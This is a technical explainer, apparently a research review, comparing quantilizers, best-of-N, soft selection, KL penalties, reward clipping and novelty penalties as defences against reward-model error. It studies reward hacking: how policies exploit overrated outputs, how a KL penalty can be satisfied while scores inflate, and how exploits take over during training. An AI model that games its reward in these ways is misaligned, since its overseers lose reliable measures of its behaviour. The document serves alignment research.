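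*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten one. A random pick is very likely safe, even if nobody can confirm that any particular apple is good. It also asks where a trustworthy base policy would come from, which matters because if the base policy already causes large harm, the quantilizer could cause ten times as much.

Best-of-N has a similar limit. The density of its pick, N · u^(N−1), never exceeds N, so best-of-10 also causes at most ten times the base policy's harm. But its pick is at the 91st percentile on average, while a top-10% quantilizer's is at the 95th.

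### Why the top stays in

Taylor proved that no rule with the same limit on harm achieves a higher average score than a quantilizer. To keep expected harm within 1/q times the base policy's, whichever options turn out to be harmful, a rule must choose each option a with probability P(a) ≤ p(a)/q, where p(a) is the base policy's probability. If one option exceeded that cap, all the harm could come from that option. The highest average score under the cap comes from giving the highest-scored option its maximum probability, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. Skipping the top options means giving their probability to lower-scored ones.

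Suppose the base policy's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the scorer never underrates an option but overrates the base policy's options by 0.5 points on average. The error is then a cost that is never negative, so the average true value is guaranteed to be at least the average score minus 0.5 times the limit on harm.

| Rule | Average score | Limit on harm, relative to base policy | Guaranteed average true value |
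|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick from everything | 50 | 1 | 49.5 |
| Top 10% | 95 | 10 | 90 |
| 89th to 99th percentile | 94 | 10 | 89 |
| 90th to 99th percentile | 94.5 | 11.1 | 88.9 |
| 98th to 99th percentile | 98.5 | 100 | 48.5 |
| Always exactly the 99th percentile | 99 | none | none |

A quantilizer with q = 10% has the best guarantee of any rule here. Cutting off the top 1% lowers the average score and weakens that guarantee, because each remaining option becomes more likely. Widening the band restores the guarantee's limit of 10 but lowers the average score further.

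The last row shows why a quantilizer randomizes. A chooser who always takes the 99th-percentile option is always taking an option that the base policy may almost never choose. That option could be overrated by a million points without noticeably changing the average error over all options.

### Where the harm would have to be

The guarantee assumes nothing about where the errors are, so it gives no reason to distrust the 99.9th percentile more than the 93rd. Someone who cuts the top needs such a reason, though the required belief is fairly mild. Let C₁ be the average cost among the top 1% of options and C₁₀ the average among the top 10%. Removing the top 1% from a top-10% quantilizer changes its expected cost from C₁₀ to

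C₁₀ − (C₁ − C₁₀) / 9.

Cutting the top 1% of options from the top 10% reduces expected harm whenever the top 1% is more harmful on average than the top 10% as a whole. The cut eliminates the harm if all of it comes from the top 1%, and increases expected harm by a ninth if none of it does.

In the earlier exploit model, 2% of outputs are exploits, which are worthless but outscore all the others. A top-10% quantilizer picks an exploit 20% of the time, the maximum its guarantee allows. Cutting the top 1% reduces that chance to 11%, and cutting the top 3% reduces it to zero. But if the exploits instead score between the 95th and 97th percentiles, the same cuts raise the chance to 22% and 29%. One forum commenter doubted that aiming lower would help much in practice, because lower bands probably contain bad actions too.

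With independent error the stakes are much smaller. The next table uses the running example, with the same Student-t and normal errors as before.

| Rule | Right under Student-t error | Right under normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 | 58% | 97% |
| Draw 1,000, drop 100, take the best left | 76% | 81% |
| Random pick from the top 10% | 73.1% | 86.9% |
| Random pick from the 90th to 99th percentile | 74.1% | 86.0% |
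| Random pick from the top 1% | 64.2% | 94.8% |
| Random pick from the 99th to 99.9th percentile | 65.0% | 94.5% |

Trimming raises or lowers a maximizer's accuracy by 16 or 17 percentage points, depending on the error, but changes a top-10% quantilizer's by only about one point. Best-of-1,000 nearly always picks from the top 1%, while a top-10% quantilizer does so a tenth of the time, so any flaw in those options affects only a tenth of its picks.

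Trimming also lowers the worst-case harm of best-of-n but raises that of a quantilizer. Best-of-1,000 can cause up to 1,000 times the base policy's harm. Dropping the winner lowers that limit to about 368, and dropping the top 100 lowers it to about 42, because the pick then varies over a wider range of quantiles. The limit rises again if the batch grows and the same fraction is dropped. With 100,000 draws and the top 10,000 dropped, it is about 420, because the pick is then very close to the 90th percentile every time. A quantilizer already spreads its picks as evenly as its limit requires, so any cut concentrates them and raises the limit.

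### Maximize, imitate or quantilize?

The guarantee so far covers costs, which can't be negative, but a scorer can also underrate options. Carey (2019) analyzes that case in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. The base policy is a set of human demonstrations, and Carey assumes that the scorer overrates them by no more than k on average. The rule that guarantees the highest average true value then depends on how wrong individual scores can be.

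| Possible errors | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Any amount too high, at most c too low | Quantilize | average score in the top share q, minus k/q, minus c(1 − q)/q |
| At most c too high, any amount too low | Maximize or imitate | highest score minus c, or average demonstration score minus k |
| Any amount too high or too low | Imitate | average demonstration score minus k |

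The first case is close to Taylor's. Adding c to every error makes all of them non-negative, and the same proof applies.

In the second case, no choice can turn out more than c worse than its score, so a chooser who departs from the demonstrations may as well take the highest score. Imitation is better if c exceeds the demonstrations' average overrating, k, by more than the highest score exceeds the demonstrations' average score. A quantilizer falls between imitating and maximizing, but every option in its top share could be overrated by the full c while a few enormously underrated options elsewhere keep the average error below k. It would then lose as much to error as a maximizer would, while starting from a lower score.

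In the third case, the same kind of offsetting means that any departure from the demonstrations can be arbitrarily bad. Student-t error falls under this case because it is unbounded in both directions. Yet in the running example, imitation is right 50% of the time and a top-10% quantilizer is right 73% of the time. The results differ because Carey's worst case allows the errors to fall on whichever options the chooser favours, while the errors in the running example are independent of true value. Anyone who assumes independence therefore needs evidence for it. Cutting off the top isn't the best rule in any of the three cases.

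Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In a driving task, where a car has to get over a hill, the score rewarded being far to the right instead of finishing quickly. In a walking task, the score rewarded leaning forward. In a pinball game, the score ignored a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. In all three tasks, agents trained to maximize the score did badly by the true measure, and the quantilizers did better.

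The comparison with plain imitation was less favourable. A quantilizer that imitated only the top 1% of demonstrations did much better than plain imitation at walking, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving and pinball. Pinball was the only task where Taylor's guarantee applied. Lack of data may partly explain the worse results, since 1% of the 380 pinball demonstrations is about four games, compared with 38 demonstrations for walking. Carey didn't test a band with the top removed, so we can't tell from these results whether a cut would have helped.

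### What would justify a cut?

In May 2023 Alex Altair asked on the forum LessWrong why quantilizers don't also cut off the top of the distribution, for example by sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles or by taking the 99th-percentile action.

One reply was that quantilizing is best if all we know is that scores are close to true values on average over the base policy. If we also know that scores quickly become less accurate toward the top, cutting the top can be best. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* develops this argument for a chooser who has a range of plausible true values for each option and a *generalization bound*, which limits how badly those ranges miss the truth on average. The best rule maximizes average true value in the worst case the bound allows.

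If the bound limits the average distance between estimate and truth, the best rule is always a quantilizer. The post instead bounds the average log-probability that the ranges assign to the truth. Under this bound, a large miss counts for less where the range is wide. The best rule is often still a quantilizer, but if the estimates at the upper end are too noisy, the best rule cuts off that end.

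A simplified version with normal uncertainty shows how this works. Suppose an option's estimated value is m, with standard deviation σ, and the average of (V − m)² / σ² over the base policy is at most B. If a rule chooses each option w times as often as the base policy does, its guaranteed average true value is

E[w · m] − √(B · E[w² · σ²]),

where both averages are over the base policy. The rule that maximizes this sets w in proportion to (m − m₀) / σ² for options above some threshold m₀, and to zero for the rest. If all estimates are equally reliable, an option twice as far above the threshold gets twice the weight. If its standard deviation is also twice as large, it gets half the weight. So this version thins out the top, without removing it, when uncertainty rises fast enough.

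The argument gives a good reason to cut the top-scored options, but it needs more information than an ordinary reward model provides. Someone has to estimate how reliable the scores are near the top, but a checked sample of 500 options contains only about five from the top 1%. The post's toy examples use an invented bound that is more than ten times the actual average loss. The post also acknowledges that such bounds provide little information about situations the training data never covered.

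The same forum reply added that if we know the distributions of both true value and error, we could calculate which percentile has the highest average true value and always take it, with no need to randomize. In the Student-t example, that is roughly the 90th percentile. *AISC team report* (Fischer, benjaminko and colleagues, 2023) works through similar cases. In one, errors are normal but each option's standard deviation is random, and the best score to choose is a moderate one.

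The reply also warned that small mistakes about the distributions can change the answer. Altair's 99th percentile would give 68% in the Student-t example, which is worse than an ordinary top-10% quantilizer. The 90th percentile gains about three points over the quantilizer if the error is Student-t and loses about six if it is normal. According to *AISC team report*, mistaken beliefs about the distributions bring back the original problem, because the chooser is again maximizing an imperfect estimate. In another example from the report, errors cluster around three values and average true value rises and falls repeatedly as the score increases, which a single cut at the top can't fix.

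### Long chains of actions

Another participant in the exchange thought cutting the top was fine if the disasters are confined to roughly the 99.99th percentile and a 99th-percentile action is good enough, as it might be for stacking blocks. The objection was that a harder goal, such as curing cancer, requires something people almost never do, so a rule that allows only fairly likely human behaviour will probably not achieve it.

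If an agent takes a 99th-percentile action at each of 100 steps, the whole sequence is far rarer than a 99th-percentile sequence, and the guarantee for a single choice no longer covers it. For example, picking from the top eighth of actions at each of two independent steps makes some pairs of actions 64 times as likely as under the base policy, whereas picking from the top eighth of pairs makes no pair more than eight times as likely.

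Sampling from the top 10% at each of 100 steps gives a limit of 10¹⁰⁰, which is too large to be useful. Cutting the top 1% at every step makes the limit about 38,000 times larger, because each cut raises it slightly and the increases multiply.

If harms at different steps add up, the total can't exceed ten times the base policy's, because that limit holds at each step. The limit on the total fails when the harm comes from a combination of actions. For example, a trading system might make a million ordinary decisions to buy or sell, which another computer records as ones and zeros and runs as a program. Each trade could be harmless even though the program is dangerous. MIRI lists repeated games among the known weaknesses of quantilizers, along with base policies whose ordinary actions tend to turn out very well or very badly.

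An agent can avoid the multiplication by quantilizing over complete plans. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* suggests building such a plan one action at a time, with each choice depending on the earlier ones, so that the whole plan has the right probability. A top-10% quantilizer then makes any plan at most ten times as likely as it is under the base policy, however long the plan is. But if the base policy produces a cure for cancer once in a billion plans, the quantilizer produces one at most once in 100 million.

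## Do softer selection rules protect better than a hard cut?

A quantilizer treats every option in its top share alike. Soft selection rules instead give more weight to options with higher scores, without always choosing the top one. How much they limit the damage from wrong scores depends on how fast an option's weight grows with its score.

### Four options, one with a score of 50

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces *soft best-of-N*, which draws N options and picks one with probability proportional to e^(S/T), where S is the option's score and T is a setting called the temperature. A temperature near zero gives ordinary best-of-N, and a very high one makes all the options about equally likely. If four options score 1, 2, 3 and 50, the chance of picking anything but the option that scored 50 at T = 1 is about 6 in 10²¹.

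Raising the temperature doesn't help much. At T = 10, the rule still picks the extreme option 97.6% of the time, even though it barely distinguishes between the ordinary scores and gives the other three options nearly equal chances.

Linear weights grow more slowly. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a rule that makes each option

max(0, (S − λ) / β)

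times as likely as under the base policy. The user chooses β, and the threshold λ then follows from the requirement that these weights average 1. With β = 14, the threshold for the four scores is 0, so each option's chance is proportional to its score. With β below 11.75, the threshold is above 3 and only the extreme option can win.

A third approach ignores the size of the scores and weights only their ranks.

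| Weights | Scored 1 | Scored 2 | Scored 3 | Scored 50 | Top option's chance if it had scored 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, T = 1 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 100% | 64% |
| Exponential, T = 10 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 97.6% | 29% |
| Linear, β = 14 | 2% | 4% | 5% | 89% | 28% |
| Exponential in rank (e, e², e³, e⁴) | 3% | 9% | 24% | 64% | 64% |

Only the rank weights are unaffected by how extreme the top score is.

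### The same rules in a large batch

With thousands of options, linear weights do much better than this small example suggests. In the running example, the Student-t error has a tail index of 3. If linear weights are used with a threshold of 1, the highest of 1,000 scores averages about 14, but hundreds of answers score above 1, so the top one is picked only about 3% of the time. This probability falls further as the number of answers, N, increases, because the total weight grows in proportion to N while the top score grows only like N^(1/3).

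Soft best-of-N weights options exponentially by score, which magnifies the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. That gap widens as N grows, so at any fixed temperature, soft best-of-N turns into plain best-of-N and its accuracy falls toward 50%.

With normal error, exponential weights have an attractive property. Since S = V + X, the weight splits into two factors,

e^(S/T) = e^(V/T) · e^(X/T).

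If error is independent of true value and the factor e^(X/T) has a finite average, that average is the same for right and wrong answers, so the factor cancels. In the limit of a large batch, the selection probabilities are then the same as if the rule were applied to true value directly. In the running example, the odds that the chosen answer is right are e^(1/T) to 1, however noisy the scorer is. For heavy-tailed error, the average of e^(X/T) is infinite at every temperature, so the factor does not cancel in this way.

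Noise still affects how many draws this takes. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the gap between the rule and its large-batch limit shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The constant of proportionality is the variance of e^(S/T) divided by its squared mean. With normal error of standard deviation 1, it is about 85 at T = ½ and about 17 million at T = ¼.

The next table gives the large-batch limits in the running example.

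| Rule | Right under Student-t error | Right under normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights on scores, T = ½ | 50% | 88% |
| Linear weights on scores, threshold 1 | 72% | 83% |
| Exponential weights on ranks, e^(12u) | 72% | 84% |
| Random pick from the top 10% | 73% | 87% |
| Drop the top 10%, take the best left | 76% | 81% |

A well-placed hard cut is the best of the five rules under Student-t error, beating the soft rules that work at all by three or four percentage points, but it is the worst under normal error.

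The rank-weighted rule does about as well as best-of-11 because putting exponential weights on the ranks of a large batch is nearly the same as drawing about a dozen options and taking the best. Best-of-N picks quantile u with density proportional to u^(N−1), which is close to a constant times e^((N−1)u) near the top of the ranking. Khalaf and colleagues use this similarity in a rule called Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of options and keeps the highest-scored one. It very closely approximates ideal exponential rank weights without generating a large batch.

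### When the top is bad, a cut wins clearly

The differences are larger when the highest-scored options are worse than average. In the earlier exploit model, 2% of outputs are worthless but outscore everything else. Exponential rank weights can pick exploits less often only by picking lower-ranked legitimate options more often. The best such weights, about e^(7.7u), give an average true value of 0.74. Best-of-7 gives 0.76, and drawing 1,000 options and dropping the top 30 gives 0.98.

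If true value falls sharply above some score, weights that always rise with score or rank give each option above that point at least as much weight as the best options below it. Only a rule whose weights can fall again at high scores avoids this. A hard cut is the simplest such rule, but the chooser has to know roughly where true value starts to fall.

### Are linear weights better than a well-chosen N?

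Huang and colleagues argue for linear weights without assuming independence. They measure the scorer by its mean squared error ε² over the base policy's outputs. Best-of-N can make an option up to N times as likely as the base policy does, so the mean squared error among chosen options can be up to N · ε². Their bound on the value that best-of-N loses therefore contains a term √(N · ε²), which grows without limit as N increases.

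For the linear rule, the loss compared with any target policy is at most about √(C · ε²), where C measures how far the target departs from the base policy. This bound doesn't worsen as N grows, and no rule can guarantee a much smaller loss. The approach is called *pessimism* because the rule avoids relying on high scores for outputs that the base policy rarely produces.

The guarantee assumes that scores and true values both lie between 0 and a known maximum. This rules out the first example, because a scorer with a maximum of 4 could never give a 50. Without a maximum, the bound is informative only if ε² is finite, which for power-law error requires a tail index above 2.

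In the experiments, a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, answered questions from three benchmarks, and four reward models scored the answers. Best-of-N used 8,192 draws. The linear rule had higher average accuracy than best-of-N in eight of the 12 combinations of benchmark and reward model, although many of the differences were within the margin of error. On grade-school maths, its largest gain over best-of-N came with the weakest reward model. In relative terms, best-of-N's accuracy was 5.6% below the base policy's, while the linear rule's was 0.9% above it. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-N was slightly ahead on the same problems.

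The comparison favours the linear rule because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for each combination but fixed N at 8,192. Sriraman and Block (2026) note in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that, in practice, best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly beat the linear rule or matched it with fewer draws.

Sriraman and Block also question the use of squared error, because multiplying every score by ten makes the scores' errors larger without changing which output best-of-N picks. They instead measure error by how often the scorer ranks two random outputs in the wrong order, and they judge a rule by its *win rate*, the chance that its choice is truly better than a fresh draw from the base policy. By this standard, best-of-N with the right N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the linear rule can be arbitrarily worse than the best alternative.

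Best-of-N still gets worse by this standard if N is too large. As a remedy, Sriraman and Block derive a rule that draws N options and picks at random from the top 1/M of them. This rule is a quantilizer, though they derive it differently, and its guarantee doesn't worsen as N grows. They expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice, since M needs tuning just as N does.

### How a KL penalty can fail

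So far the base policy has stayed fixed while a rule chose among its outputs. Training changes the policy itself, rewarding it for high-scoring outputs until it produces more of them. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original policy, to keep it where the scorer is reliable. The standard measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a new policy P and a base policy Q it is

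KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

summed over all outputs x. It is zero when the two policies are the same. Picking at random from the top 10% has a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.3, and best-of-1,000 has one of about 5.9.

The policy that maximizes the average score S minus β times the KL divergence from the original policy multiplies each output's original probability by e^(S/β), up to a constant. Soft best-of-N uses the same exponential weights, with β as the temperature, so the KL penalty has the same weakness against heavy tails.

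Kwa and colleagues make this precise in four theorems. Their Theorem 1 says that if the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. To construct one, choose a target c and a very high score t. Raise the total probability of all outputs scoring above t to c/t, keeping their relative proportions, and scale down everything else to make room. The outputs above t alone then contribute at least (c/t) · t = c to the average score. The cost is roughly

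(c/t) · ln[(c/t) / P(S > t)].

For heavy-tailed scores, −ln P(S > t) grows more slowly than t, so dividing by t sends the cost to zero.

In the running example with Student-t error and c = 10, the numbers are as follows.

| t | Probability of scoring above t, before | After | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1 in 900,000 | 10% | about 15 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 900 million | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 |
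| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 |

The average score rises from 0.5 to about 15 in every row, but the share of right answers stays at about 50%. In the last row, the new policy is almost identical to the old one, except that one output in 100,000 has an extremely high score.

The KL divergence allows this because it measures only the logarithm of how much more likely an output becomes. In the second row, outputs above 1,000 become about nine million times as likely, which has a logarithm of about 16. A top-10% quantilizer would never make an output more than ten times as likely. The penalty behind Huang and colleagues' linear rule, half the average of (P/Q − 1)² over the base policy, would be about 45,000 for the same policy. That penalty also eventually fails if the tail index is below 2.

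Theorem 2 covers light tails, where a small KL divergence allows only a small change in the average. With normal errors of standard deviation σ, a policy can raise the average error by at most σ · √(2 · KL). Raising it by 15 standard deviations would take a KL divergence of at least 112.

Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, but the reward model usually scores only the finished text. Any set of probabilities for finished texts corresponds to some set of next-token probabilities, so a language model can represent the policy in the table. Theorem 2, applied to true value, shows that such a policy isn't useful if true value is light-tailed. A policy with almost no KL divergence from the base policy must then have almost the same average true value, whatever its score, even if error and value are dependent.

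The theorems show that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. If a policy produces an output once in 900 million attempts, training can't reinforce that output until the policy happens to produce it. Kwa and colleagues also point out that many other policies score well under the penalty, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

### When the penalty works

Theorem 4 covers the favourable case, in which error and true value are light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper limit. The average true value of the best policy then grows without limit as the penalty gets weaker, because the error's factor e^(X/β) affects good and bad outputs equally and cancels out, as before. Strictly, the argument needs tails lighter than every exponential, such as normal tails. For example, if the error is exponential with mean 1 and β is 1 or less, the penalized score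 has no maximum, so there is no best policy.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, describe a related guarantee that doesn't require independence. The KL-penalized policy has the highest average true value in the worst case, as long as the average of e^(X/β) over the base policy's outputs is at most 1. Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the choice, so in effect the average only has to be finite, and its size determines how strong the guarantee is. With heavy-tailed error, the average is infinite for every β, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

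A worst-case guarantee can still be weak. In the earlier example, errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones. The odds that an output of the KL-penalized policy is right are e^(1/β − 3/(2β²)) to 1. Accuracy peaks at 54% with β = 3, and falls to 38% with β = 1 and 2% with β = ½. Discarding every answer that scored above 1.7 and taking the best of the rest gave 69% accuracy.

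### Clipping matters in training

In best-of-N, clipping can only create ties for the top score. Training uses the size of the scores, so clipping can change its result a great deal.

A simple training method makes each option more or less likely in proportion to how far its score is above or below the batch average. For scores of 1, 2, 3 and 50, the average is 14, so training pushes the first three down by 13, 12 and 11 and the last one up by 36. It discourages the option that scored 3 almost as strongly as the one that scored 1. If the top score is clipped to 4, the average is 2.5 and the pushes become −1.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +1.5. The extreme option still gets the largest push upward, but the differences among the other three are now large relative to the pushes they receive.

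Clipping also blocks the construction in Theorem 1, because any score above the limit counts only as the limit. Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents this kind of failure.

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of limiting rewards while training a small language model, Gemma2-2B. Another model compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's, so a 50% win rate means no change. The win rates are corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers.

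| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0% |
| Score rescaled to between 0 and 1 by the running minimum and maximum | 67% |
| S-shaped function of the score minus a reference answer's score | 71% |

In a separate test, a fixed ceiling on the score also reduced the damage, and a lower ceiling helped more. The moving clip probably failed because its limit rises as the policy learns to score higher, so the policy can always gain by raising its score further. By the end of the moving-clip run, the model's answers were more than three times as long as at the start.

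The S-shaped function that Fu and colleagues recommend rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1. It wouldn't change which option best-of-N picks for a single prompt, because it preserves the order of the scores. Its advantage in training was smaller with a method that doesn't use a *critic*, a second network that learns to predict rewards. Fu and colleagues think much of the benefit comes from keeping the critic stable, so these results aren't direct evidence that extreme scores were wrong.

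Kwa and colleagues warn against clipping a heavy-tailed true value, as in their stock-trading example. They also warn that limiting the average score can fail. If training maximizes a bounded function of the average score, minus a KL penalty, and scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can come close to the maximum through a tiny number of extremely high scores with almost no KL penalty. Useful departures from the base policy then add almost nothing to the objective. Limiting each score separately avoids this problem.

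A fixed cap on the KL divergence doesn't solve the problem either. Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the scorer, and how extreme those exploits are. Once exploits supply most of the average score, making them more frequent raises the score more than improving ordinary answers does. The policy may then use its limited KL divergence for exploits and let quality decline.

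### A trimmed share can stop working during training

Trimming by rank has a different weakness in training. Each round changes what the policy produces, so the top 1% of outputs can contain very different things today and next week.

A simple model shows how quickly this can go wrong. In each round, the developers drop the top 1% of outputs by score, then train the policy to imitate the next 10%. Exploits outscore everything else. If a share ε of outputs are exploits, with ε between 1% and 11%, their share in the next round is

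(ε − 0.01) / 0.1.

With trimming, exploits that start at 1% of the policy's outputs disappear after one round, but exploits that start at 1.2% rise to 2%, then 10%, then 90%, and then make up all of its outputs. The tipping point is 1.11%. Without trimming, exploits would take over in three rounds even from a starting share of 0.1%. Trimming therefore helps a lot below the tipping point, but above it, trimming only delays the takeover by about a round.

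In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, one successful trick could come to dominate a model's outputs, which suggests that exploits can become more common during actual training as well as in the theoretical model. Someone who trims the highest-scored outputs during training would have to keep measuring the exploit rate and adjusting the share they discard. A fixed score limit would change that share automatically, but as the policy improves, its honest answers may exceed the limit too.

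### Tuning the softness

A chooser who has some outputs with known true values can tune a soft rule directly. HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm for finding the best N, can also set the strength b of exponential weights. It first replaces each score with its quantile u, so it uses rank weights e^(bu) and avoids the collapse that affects raw scores. The average true value of the chosen option changes with b at the rate

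Cov(V, u),

computed over the options that the rule would choose. If higher-ranked options are still better on average within that group, b should rise, and if they are worse, b should fall. HedgeTune looks for the b where the covariance is zero. If the value curve has several peaks, there can be more than one such b, and not all of them are good.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this on the 60,000 responses described earlier, in which only the top 5% had corrupted scores. With about 50 or more draws, soft selection with the best b had an average true value about 10% higher than plain best-of-N. At 50 draws, best-of-N picks from the corrupted 5% 92% of the time. Dropping the top 5% would have been even better here, because the remaining scores were exactly right.

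They also ran a more realistic test with 800 prompts and 12,600 answers to each. Small reward models, trained on preferences from a larger one, scored the answers, and the larger model's scores stood in for true value. Where true value rose and then fell as N grew, the tuned soft rule reached the peak and stayed there. For some small models whose scores conflicted with the larger model's throughout, the best b was zero, which means picking at random.

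Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend the idea to several scorers. They use a small labelled sample to set each scorer's weight, which can become negative if the scorer tends to rank worse answers higher. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses no labels and sets the rule for each prompt from an estimate of the tail of that prompt's scores.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

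All these rules use only the scores, so they cannot distinguish a deserved 50 from a mistaken 50. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, add a measure of how unfamiliar an answer is. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network does this badly for answers unlike those it trained on, so they subtract a multiple of its error from each answer's score and pick the answer with the highest result.

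They tested the method with up to 512 draws from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. They trained the network only on answers to grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), so the other two benchmarks were new to it.

| Benchmark | Score only: best N / N = 512 | Score minus penalty: best N / N = 512 | Penalty only: best N / N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% / 71.5% | 82.6% / 81.1% | 81.3% / 80.3% |
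| MATH-500 | 11.5% / 8.5% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 13.6% / 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% / 1.7% | 18.5% / 11.0% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points at 512 draws, and by 3.3 points when each method used its best N. Yu and colleagues also cite a 15.5% gain, but this is the relative gain of their method at its best N over the score alone at 512 draws.

On the two harder benchmarks, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the score worked best. Using the reward model's score therefore made results worse there, and discarding the top-scored answers could have matched that rule only if the cut reached far down the ranking.

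Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also ignored the required format, which most typical answers followed. In another example, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first.

Larger versions of the network reproduced the reward model's representations with about half the error, but accuracy was one to two points lower because they could also reproduce the representations of unfamiliar answers well. The penalty would also lower the score of an excellent answer if the base policy rarely writes answers of that kind. This matters little on benchmarks where every correct answer is worth the same, but it could matter a great deal where a few exceptional options hold most of the value.

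## What can the scores alone reveal about the tail?

The scores of 1,000 answers reveal something about whether the error has a heavy tail, but the same scores can come from a scorer whose top answers are excellent or from one whose top answers are junk. Checking how good the answers really are would distinguish the two, but it can be slow and expensive.

### The Hill estimator

The standard tool for estimating a tail index is the *Hill estimator*, which the statistician Bruce Hill published in 1975. If scores above some level u follow a power law with tail index a, then for any s above u,

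P(S > s | S > u) = (s / u)^(−a).

The logarithm of S/u then follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1/a. Averaging the logarithms of the scores above u, each divided by u, therefore estimates 1/a. In practice u is one of the scores. With scores sorted from highest to lowest and the top K in use,

estimate of 1/a = (1/K) · Σ ln(s_i / s_(K+1)), summed over i = 1 to K.

Suppose the ten scores are 12, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3.5, 3, 2.5, 2 and 1, and K is 4. The fifth-highest score, 4, is the threshold. Dividing the top four scores by it gives 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.25, whose logarithms are 1.10, 0.69, 0.41 and 0.22. Their average is about 0.605, so the estimated tail index is 1/0.605, or roughly 1.65.

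The standard error of that estimate is about the estimate divided by √K, so with four scores it is about 50% of the estimate. Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 scores that really are in the tail. If only the top 1% of scores follow the power law, that means drawing about 10,000 answers.

The result also depends on K. On the same list, K = 2 gives an index of 2.0, K = 6 gives 1.5 and K = 8 gives 1.1. Raising K makes the estimate steadier because it uses more scores, but it also brings in ordinary scores that don't follow the power law. Analysts usually draw a *Hill plot*, which shows the estimate for every K, and look for a stretch where the estimate stays flat.

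The next table gives the index that the estimator would report from a very large sample of errors centred at zero.

| Errors used | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Top 1% | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.0 | 12 |

The Student-t column settles at the true value of 3. The normal distribution has no tail index, so its column keeps rising, but anyone who looked only at the top 10% would mistake it for a power law with an index of 3.4. With 1,000 draws, the top 1% is ten values, and the estimates would be about 2.8 ± 0.9 for the Student-t and 7.7 ± 2.4 for the normal. Ten values are often enough to tell these two distributions apart, but not to tell an index of 3 from an index of 4.

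Reward model scores also have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change which answer best-of-N picks, but it raises the estimated tail index at K = 4 from 1.7 to 4.4. Other rescalings distort the index more. If scores are exponential with an average of 1, replacing each score S with e^S produces a power law with an index of 1, and best-of-N still makes the same choices. The tail index is informative about the value curve only on a scale where the score is true value plus an independent error.

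### Two plots that go with it

A *log-survival plot* shows the logarithm of the share of scores above s, plotted against s. An exponential tail gives a straight line, a normal tail gives a curve that falls ever more steeply, and a heavy tail gives a curve that flattens out. The eventual steepness is λ, the limit of the log-density slope. If the error is independent of true value and true value is bounded, λ determines the limit that the average true value of options scoring above s approaches as s increases.

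Gui and colleagues recommend drawing this plot for wrong answers only. If a wrong answer is worth 0, its score equals its error, so the plot shows the distribution of errors. This requires labels, and it leaves out right answers. In the earlier example, where wrong answers had normal errors with twice the spread of right ones, the plot for wrong answers would bend downward, which looks reassuring even though best-of-1,000 almost never picks a right answer. Comparing the plots for right and wrong answers would reveal the problem.

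A *quantile plot* graphs the sorted scores against the values expected from a reference distribution, such as the exponential. Of 1,000 exponential scores with an average of 1, the three highest should be near 7.5, 6.5 and 6.0. With the actual scores on the vertical axis, the points bend upward from a straight line if the tail is heavier than exponential and downward if it is lighter. The highest point is unreliable because its standard deviation is about 1.3 even when the scores are exponential.

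### What Kwa and colleagues measured in 2024

Kwa and colleagues applied these tools to two open reward models from 2023, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. The models scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat.

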